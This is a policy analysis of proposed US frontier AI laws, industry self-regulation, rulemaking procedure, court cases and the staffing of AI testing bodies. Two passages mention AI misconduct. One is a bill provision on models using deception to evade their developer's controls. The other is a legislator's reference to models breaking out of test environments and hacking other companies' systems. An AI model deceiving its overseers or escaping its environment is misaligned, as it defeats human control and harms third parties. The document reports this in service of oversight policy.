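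**The FRONTIER Act.** In July the two sponsors introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. It narrowed the override to new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties in three tiers, each of which adds to the one before:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
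- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed private verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time.

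The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a difficult judgement to leave to a private firm, because the bill contains no common measure for comparing, say, faster medical research with a small chance of mass death.

The definition of a critical safety incident also changed between the June draft and the July bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not include a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls. The July bill includes such deception if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

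The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary of commerce for AI security to run the system. The official would have 180 days to make three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objected that the July bill established this office in a single line of its definitions while relying on it for nearly everything. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report a violation.

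Trahan revised the bill again in November to change the regulator and leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. According to Hashim and his co-authors, the bill remains the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the release that Targeted News Service carried. The bill would create a licensing system with pre-market approval for advanced models. Independent verification organisations would assess the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that, after the assessment, FRONTIER would let a developer release a model unless the government intervenes, while MONITOR would make the developer wait for permission.

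Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before public release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

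The draft would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a developer's capabilities or development resources could grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE goes further than the other proposals here because it could regulate how models are developed, while the others regulate models once they exist.

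| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with new powers for CAISI |
| Firms covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger firms (July text) | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Main duties | Safety frameworks, reports and audits | Approval before release | Federal safety standards, testing before public or internal use, liability |
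| Who assesses models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Status and timetable | Revised in November; main rules due within 180 days of passage (July text) | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft; most measures start after 18 months |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three would give the government some power to block a dangerous model. They would also put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. None would create an independent commission like the NRC.

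Their prospects in the current Congress are poor. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their proposals in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

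### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and circulated it to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Like the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk and would override state frontier AI laws. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. To stop a release, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department's view or the evaluators'.

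In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) gathered objections to the bill and added his own. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not require it to weigh the harm of allowing the release. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law.

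In his opinion piece, Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. His main complaint is that only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules, because the draft would override state laws and leave the department unable to write standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a law which overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

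Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fears government action against itself more than a government too weak to regulate everyone. Its fear of being targeted is understandable after the export controls of June, and a court is a reasonable check on an official who singles out a company for political reasons. But the draft's court would also decide from scratch the technical question of whether a model was dangerous, with a generalist judge in place of the agency's experts.

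### The case for and against a new agency

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act argue mainly from recent accidents. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Maloy argued more modestly that developers should have clear rules and an outside check on their work before powerful systems go into wide use. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring them at every developer.

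These arguments support legal compulsion more clearly than they support a new agency, since a supervised SRO could also bind every developer. The sponsors' stronger argument for a public agency is its independence from the industry.

Some critics of detailed government rules doubt that officials can keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, warned in a statement published by Capitol Releases against writing supposedly perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, and he supported the July FRONTIER Act because it would create a market for them. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that such a market is necessary. It argues that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a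 private industry built from scratch. This argument is persuasive as long as there are few developers and the government can hire the testers.

Others worry that regulation will slow innovation, a concern to which CSIS attributes the federal government's earlier opposition to state laws. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 reflected a related worry about regulating before there is enough evidence. The 2026 incidents have weakened the objection that the risks are hypothetical, but they do not show which rules would have prevented them.

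Political control is a harder problem for supporters of a public regulator. An administration could use a licensing power to punish a company it disliked or favour one it liked. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, which could conflict with the work of a regulator inside the department. Congress faced a similar conflict in nuclear power, and in 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, to create the NRC. Keeping state laws in force offers some protection, because a weak or partisan federal regulator would not be the only one, but developers may then have to satisfy several regulators at once.

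Even a well-designed agency would take time to start work. The EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models two years after the AI Act entered into force. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would be delayed by 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, federal safety standards would not bind developers until the second half of 2028.

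## How each model makes binding rules

Congress is unlikely to write test scores into a statute, so whichever body it chose to oversee frontier AI would have to set them by rule and update them as models improved. Supporters of self-regulation expect an industry body to do this much faster than an agency.

Suppose a binding rule forbids the release of any model that scores above 40 out of 100 on the biological risk test from the earlier example. A new model scores 35 and passes, but experts then find that it gives an untrained person real help in making a weapon. The overseer wants to lower the limit to 25 before other developers release similar models.

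### A government agency's rule

The Administrative Procedure Act sets the basic rulemaking procedure for US agencies. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but agencies usually allow about 60 days for important rules. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a major rule.

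These periods add up to only three or four months, and most of the delay comes from other work. Staff have to draft the rule and estimate its costs and benefits. A White House office reviews significant rules before the proposal and again before the final version, normally for up to 90 days each time. The agency also has to answer every serious objection, because a company can sue and judges can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important point. GAO, the congressional auditor, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken between one year and nearly 14, with an average of about four. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average.

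A quick agency might take 21 months to set the new limit: six drafting the rule, three in White House review, two taking comments, six answering them, three in a second White House review and one waiting for the rule to take effect. Developers would probably argue that the test does not predict real harm and that 25 is an arbitrary number, while biosecurity researchers might want a lower one.

An agency can skip the comment stage for good cause, which includes cases where waiting for comments would be "contrary to the public interest". Courts read this exception narrowly, but a model that helps people make biological weapons would be one of the stronger cases for using it. An agency could also write a first rule that lets it update the limit through a shorter procedure. The EU gets a similar benefit by keeping technical detail in its code of practice rather than in the AI Act.

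### A FINRA rule

FINRA's staff draft a rule, committees that include people from member firms advise on it, and the board votes. For larger changes, FINRA often consults members and the public first. It then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it and takes comments, usually for 21 days.

The SEC has 45 days after publishing an ordinary filing to approve it, reject it or open formal proceedings, and can extend this to 90 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. An agency writing its own rule usually has no comparable deadline, and delay leaves the old rule in place.

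Filings that cover fees, internal administration, interpretations of existing rules, or uncontroversial changes take effect immediately. An uncontroversial change must not significantly affect investor protection or burden competition, and although it takes effect immediately, it normally does not apply for 30 days. The SEC can suspend any of these changes within 60 days and begin a full review.

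Under an AI version of this system, new questions for the biological test might take effect immediately. The lower limit probably would not, because it could keep a competitor's product off the market. If the SRO took two months to draft it and the supervisor approved it at the first deadline, the change would take about four months. With a consultation and formal proceedings, it would take just over a year. The SEC can put a change into effect immediately when investors need protection, and Congress could give an AI supervisor the same power for urgent threats.

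If the SRO refused to lower the limit, the supervisor would need a power like the SEC's to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses this power. The SEC has to publish its own proposal and take comments before amending a rule, so the supervisor would have to follow a procedure much like an ordinary agency's. The threat of amendment may make an SRO cooperate, but amending the rule would be slow.

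### A grid reliability standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the electricity grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC gives the industry a more direct vote than FINRA does. A drafting team made up largely of industry experts writes a standard and publishes it for comment, initially for 45 days. Grid companies, large customers and other interested groups then vote in ten segments, and the standard needs a weighted two-thirds majority to pass. If it fails, the team revises it and holds another ballot. Once a standard passes, NERC's board adopts it and sends it to FERC.

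FERC can approve the standard or send all or part of it back. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, and the statute sets no deadline for its decision. FERC can order NERC to address a particular problem by a certain date, but it cannot write the standard itself. Thomas goes slightly too far in claiming that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response, since the Federal Power Act lets FERC take action against NERC to enforce its orders.

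Under this procedure, adopting the lower limit might take 16 months: four for drafting, two for the first comment period and vote, three for a revision and second vote, one for the board and six for the supervisor. The vote is the riskiest stage. If 12 developers each had one vote and the rule needed a two-thirds majority, any five of them could block it.

| | Government agency | FINRA model | NERC model |
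|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | Agency staff | SRO staff, with committees | Industry drafting team |
| Who must agree? | Agency, after White House review | SRO board and supervisor | Industry ballot, SRO board and supervisor |
| Deadline for government approval | Usually none | 45 to 240 days after publication | None |
| Estimated time to lower the limit | 21 months | 4 to 13 months | 16 months |
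| Fast route | Good-cause exception | Immediate effect for some changes | Supervisor's order with a deadline |
| Main chance to object | Public comments, then court | SRO committees, comments to the supervisor, then court | Industry ballot, comments to the supervisor, then court |

The time estimates are illustrations and assume that nobody delays the rule in court.

### Are self-regulatory organisations faster?

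Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy makes a more limited claim about speed than Thomas does. In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he says an SRO could keep its benchmarks current while the government decided what became binding. The procedures above support Hoefer's claim better than Thomas's, because an SRO can quickly change how it tests, but a change that costs its members money can take years.

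In January 2014 FINRA asked for comments on a proposed rule requiring brokers to collect collateral for certain mortgage-bond trades. The SEC approved the rule in June 2016. Firms objected to the cost, and FINRA repeatedly postponed the rule before softening it. It took effect in May 2024, more than ten years after the consultation began.

NERC has been slow to make rules on cybersecurity and winter weather. In January 2008 FERC approved NERC's first mandatory cybersecurity standards and ordered extensive changes to them. NERC made the changes in stages, and FERC did not approve the version meant to complete them until November 2013. Utilities had until 2016 to comply. After a freeze caused blackouts across the Southwest in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation at power stations. FERC approved the first mandatory standard for cold-weather plans in August 2021, six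 months after a worse freeze killed more than 200 people in Texas. The standard took effect in April 2023.

NERC moved much faster after gunmen attacked a California substation in April 2013. FERC waited until March 2014 to order a physical security standard, but it gave NERC only 90 days, and NERC delivered it in eleven weeks. FERC then took six months to approve it. Industry experts can therefore draft quickly when a supervisor sets a deadline and the threat is obvious.

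These cases undermine the idea that SROs are inherently fast, though they do not show that SROs are slower than agencies on average. GAO's figures come from substantial rules, while many SRO filings are minor, so a fair comparison would need to match rules of similar importance. Congress could set deadlines for a public agency too, but it would find the SEC's default approval harder to reproduce, because a public regulator has no separate supervisor whose inaction could count as approval.

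### Why private rules need government control

An SRO could move faster still if its rules took effect without any government involvement, but the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this. The modern doctrine comes largely from two Supreme Court cases about coal. In the first, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set maximum hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some firms regulate their competitors. For the same reason, Congress could not give legal force to whatever limits Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed among themselves.

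Congress then tried a different arrangement. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission. The case is the main legal foundation for a supervised SRO. Developers could draft the new biological limit so long as a government agency made the final decision.

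The Court reaffirmed the principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a private company's role in calculating the charges that pay for subsidised telephone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures before they took effect. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". An AI SRO could not make the same argument, because deciding how much biological risk is acceptable is a policy choice.

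### The horse-racing cases

The closest modern parallel to an AI SRO is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit corporation that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve or reject each rule within 60 days. At first it could check only whether a rule was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's policy.

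The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the Authority's rules, as the SEC can change FINRA's. All three appeals courts to consider the revised rule-making system have accepted it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

The Authority's enforcement powers remain in dispute. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit that they were unconstitutional. The Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, search property, impose fines and seek injunctions without the FTC's permission. The FTC could review a penalty only after the Authority had enforced the law, and an appeal did not automatically pause the penalty. Duncan compared the system to a city that let private car enthusiasts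 stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later.

The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority did not have the final say over enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the FTC could use its rule-making power to control how the Authority did its work. Duncan replied that the FTC could not use a rule to rewrite the division of powers in the statute. The Eighth Circuit also upheld the enforcement system in 2024, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside, and the Eighth Circuit had not issued a new one by July 2026.

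The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold while the losing side goes to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and other states have separately asked the justices to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The Supreme Court's *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) docket shows that their opponents had until 28 August to respond.

The rule-making part of these cases is encouraging for an AI SRO. The horse-racing challengers complained that a rule might bind them before the FTC could change it. Duncan answered that the FTC could delay the rule's effective date, and that a remaining gap did not invalidate the whole system. Thomas would have the supervisor approve every new rule in advance, but Duncan's reasoning leaves more room for a fast track. Routine test updates might survive a challenge if the supervisor could stop them before they took effect, although no court has decided this for AI.

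The enforcement ruling is a bigger obstacle. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, Congress could not let an AI SRO investigate a developer and suspend its model if the supervisor reviewed the decision only afterwards. A safer statute would let the supervisor approve or stop each step and bring cases itself. Thomas's plan gives the supervisor its own enforcement powers, so its position would be closer to the SEC's than the FTC's. Duncan noted that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules, revoke its status and remove its directors, but expressly declined to decide whether FINRA was constitutional.

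### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA faced its own challenge when it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm. Alpine argued that FINRA was either a private body using government power without enough oversight or a government body with improperly appointed leaders. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. The panel was unanimous on this point but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

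According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because expulsion would force Alpine to close its securities business, and a later SEC decision could not undo that. The ruling was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers in place.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. The Justice Department had told the Court the case was an "especially poor vehicle for review" at that stage, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that the department opposed the appeal without defending FINRA's structure.

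In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's whole complaint and held that FINRA was a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Alpine would have to take its claim of a right to a jury trial directly to an appeals court. By then FINRA had changed its expulsion rules in response to the 2024 decision.

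Suspending a model is harsher than a fine but milder than expulsion. The developer would keep its business and any other models, and the supervisor could lift the suspension. But the developer could not recover months of lost sales on appeal, and a start-up with only one model might not survive. A suspension of a few days with rapid government review would therefore be easier to defend under *Alpine* than an indefinite one. It would be safest for the supervisor to review the decision before it took effect. Delay would matter most if a dangerous model were already in use, so the statute would need to require a decision within hours or days.

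### What Trump v. Slaughter changes

Until 2026, Congress could protect the members of a public commission, but not the heads of ordinary government departments, from dismissal except for specified causes such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for FTC commissioners, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so if officials use that power, the president must be able to dismiss them at will.

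The decision directly covers only the FTC, but similar removal protections at dozens of agencies, including FERC, now appear legally weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of that body's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack.

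A commission for AI would therefore probably have little more protection from the president than an office inside the Commerce Department. This removes one of the main reasons to prefer a commission. It also strengthens Thomas's case for an SRO with its own board, although a president who opposed the lower biological limit could still tell the supervisor to reject it.

Congress can still limit the president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests Senate confirmation, quorum requirements and supermajority votes. On a commission with members from both parties, a supermajority rule could stop the president's side from acting alone. It could also let the minority block an urgent change, so Congress would have to choose between keeping the commission independent of the president and letting it act quickly.

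*Slaughter* may also create legal problems for SROs. The majority described carrying out Congress's instructions against private parties as executive power. Duncan, writing 18 days earlier, had called investigations, penalties and lawsuits "quintessentially executive functions". If courts took the same view of an AI SRO's work, they might ask why its board should be outside the president's control, and the independence that Thomas values would become a reason to strike the SRO down.

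### The constitutional objection to a FINRA for AI

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law considered this problem in a paper on whether such a body could survive constitutional scrutiny. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier finds a serious argument for delegation. Frazier cites the government's limited expertise, its slow procedures, and its poor suitability for making the large investments that safety science needs. Other countries might also trust an independent evaluator more than one the US government ran alone. But Frazier considers the argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and its advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

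The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, objects that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause, the part of the Constitution that governs how federal officers are appointed (Morgan 2026, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*). FINRA enforces federal law, yet neither the president nor a department head appointed the people who write its rules and examine firms. Morgan concludes that a FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional for the same reason. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, makes a similar argument about private bodies to which Congress has given government power.

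Courts have so far rejected this objection. Howell rejected it for FINRA, and the Fifth Circuit rejected it for the horse-racing authority, though it struck down the authority's enforcement powers. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that, under Supreme Court precedent, the Appointments Clause did not apply because the authority was a private corporation. The district court had noted that the government neither created the authority nor appointed its directors. A racetrack company, Gulf Coast Racing, has asked the Supreme Court to reconsider, and Supreme Court Report listed its petition as pending in September 2026.

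Under this reasoning, an AI SRO needs enough government control to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but too much could make it a government body whose directors need federal appointments. Thomas, for example, suggests that the statute might name the first independent governors. This one-time choice would probably not turn the SRO into a government body, but it would give challengers an argument they did not have against the horse-racing authority.

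Hoefer's reply in the Washington Examiner, which does not name Morgan, is to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The SRO would test models, investigate failures and recommend action. A federal supervisor would approve or rewrite binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. Hoefer would start with voluntary membership because he thinks the constitutional problem becomes serious once membership is compulsory. Any compulsory system would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

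Prior review answers the nondelegation objection better than it answers Morgan's, because Morgan objects to private staff enforcing federal law at all. If the SRO only advised and the supervisor issued every binding order, most of Morgan's objection would be answered too. But the supervisor would then need enough experts of its own to judge the SRO's recommendations, and the shortage of such experts in government was a main reason for wanting an SRO.

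## Staff, money and access to technical information

To judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, an overseer needs people who can test it, money and computing power to run the tests, and access to what the developer knows. A body can have some of these without the others. CAISI, the US testing centre, has respected scientists but very little money. The EU's AI Office has strong legal rights to information but fewer than 80 people in the units that would use those rights.

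### Pay and headcounts

Thomas uses roughly $1 million a year as the benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. The maximum salary on the main US federal pay scale is $197,200 in Washington in 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *GENERAL GRADE SALARY TABLE 2026-DFW* has the same limit. Fees from the nuclear industry cover most of the commission's costs, so fee funding does not by itself let a regulator pay more.

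In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 in 2026. At the highest level, almost half of the pay is a technical allowance added to the civil-service salary. Even the top figure, about $190,000, is slightly below the American limit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found lower salaries in EU job postings, from $55,000 to $120,000, although EU staff pay little tax.

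FINRA has no statutory pay limit, and its chief executive has earned more than $2.5 million a year. But FINRA mostly employs examiners, lawyers and analysts, and it spends around $200,000 per employee on pay and benefits. An AI SRO that paid its engineers $1 million each would be doing something FINRA has not done.

The British institute has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertisement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which implies that CAISI has fewer than 70. The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, but much of its work is promoting AI rather than regulating it. Just over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety and compliance units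 together have 71 people, and about 40 more posts are expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A panel of 60 outside scientists also advises the office.

Britain built its team with top salaries no higher than the US federal limit, so pay cannot be CAISI's only problem. The British institute competes with London salaries, which are lower than San Francisco's, and this helps it recruit. It can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality, whereas CAISI accepts only US citizens. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was not recruiting in late September, when NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of its teams as closed to applicants. The British institute had no technical vacancies in November either, according to the AI Security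 Institute's *Careers* page.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable this year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Representative Ro Khanna noted in a letter to the commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026). In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

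ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes critics' fears that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others quoted in the report think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). CAISI and the British institute still published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the halt was not complete. But researchers who could earn several times as much elsewhere may be reluctant to join a body that might not publish their work.

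### Secondments and special hiring powers

The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that he wanted talented people to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government can arrange these in several ways, each of which reduces the agency's independence.

**Special appointments.** The think tank IFP notes that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can exceed the normal pay limit for senior scientists and for some jobs outside the ordinary civil service. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would extend NIST's power to hire critical technical experts until 2035 (congress.wiki, 2026). These recruits leave their old employers, so they formally have no divided loyalty. But Burns's dismissal suggests that a background at one developer can become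 a political liability.

The AI Office will give its latest recruits one-year contracts, which it can extend to six years in total, according to the European Commission (2026). Short contracts bring in fresh knowledge, but they also mean that an official checking a developer may soon need a job, and developers are among the most likely employers.

A US law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Borrowed staff usually have weaker ties to AI companies, but IFP considers the loans a stopgap that could not staff even a minimal version of CAISI.

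**Loans from companies.** The US Tech Force, a programme for early-career engineers, has about thirty partner companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Partners can nominate employees for temporary government service. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that the Justice Department has agreed to let employees on leave keep company shares they have not yet fully earned, though ethics experts were sceptical. Tech Force is not a scheme for testing frontier models, but if CAISI used it for that, the conflict of interest would be acute. An engineer holding OpenAI shares would gain if OpenAI's model passed or a rival's model failed.

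An overseer could bar seconded staff from any case involving their employer or its competitors, but there are so few frontier developers that this would exclude seconded staff from most of the work. Thomas proposes a better solution, in which company staff help draft rules while the SRO's permanent employees do the testing and auditing. This would keep company staff out of individual decisions, but the companies would still influence which tests exist. Conflicts of interest are less of a problem when nuclear operators lend staff to INPO, because the operators rarely compete for customers as directly as AI developers do.

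### Annual budgets

CAISI received $10 million from Congress in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years. A $10 million loan, spread over two years, brings its annual funding to about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, almost six times as much, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing facilities.

The administration has asked for $27 million for CAISI in 2027. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for basic testing and $84 million for everything the administration's AI plan asks CAISI to do. A House bill would authorise $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, and Transformer reports that a House spending ceiling blocked the increase. At a market rate of $1 million each, 50 engineers would cost $50 million, more than twice what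 the bill would authorise, and that excludes computers.

Annual appropriations keep an agency answerable to elected politicians, but they let politicians underfund it without repealing its powers, and they adjust slowly when its workload jumps. IFP points out that the administration prepared its 2027 budget request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP considers a significant advance in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

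| Body | Staff | Pay for technical or professional staff | Latest annual budget | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Probably under 70 | Up to $197,200 for most posts | About $15 million, including a loan | Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200 | £65,000 to £145,000 | £66 million | British government |
| EU AI Office | Over 140, with 71 in the safety and compliance units | $55,000 to $120,000 in earlier postings | Part of the Commission's budget | EU budget |
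| NRC | Under 3,000 | Up to $197,200 for most posts | Just under $1 billion | Mostly fees from licence holders |
| FINRA | About 4,000 | No statutory limit | $1.66 billion in operating revenue | Mainly member firms |

### Fees from the industry

The NRC charges reactor owners an annual fee of a little over $5 million per reactor and bills them by the hour for licensing work and inspections. These fees cover most of the NRC's costs, but Congress still decides how much it may spend each year. FINRA has more financial freedom because its board sets its budget and it can change its fees without waiting for the SEC's approval.

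FINRA has so many members that it can risk offending any one of them, but an AI SRO would have only a few. If five developers shared IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million, only a third of one percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales. But a company that could withhold its share could threaten to cut the budget by a fifth. Thomas's compulsory levy on computing providers would remove that threat.

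The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits a market of private auditors better than a compulsory levy, because issuers could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings, whereas a developer paying a levy could not choose its examiner. The Council would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders would pay for defining what counts as safe.

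### What drug-review fees changed

The best evidence on industry fees comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. In 1992, when reviews were slow and the FDA was short of staff, Congress let it charge drug companies for reviews, on condition that the money added to public funding instead of replacing it. In return, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. It renegotiates these targets with the industry every five years, and Congress then renews the fees. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year, and fees now supply most of the money for drug review.

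GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Extra staff seem to explain much of the drop. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) concluded that the number of reviewers mattered more than who paid for them, so Congress might have achieved similar gains with public money.

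The effect on quality is less certain. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Within 16 years of approval, about 27% of the later drugs had received a serious new warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21% of the earlier ones. The FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings, so the difference does not prove that the fees lowered standards.

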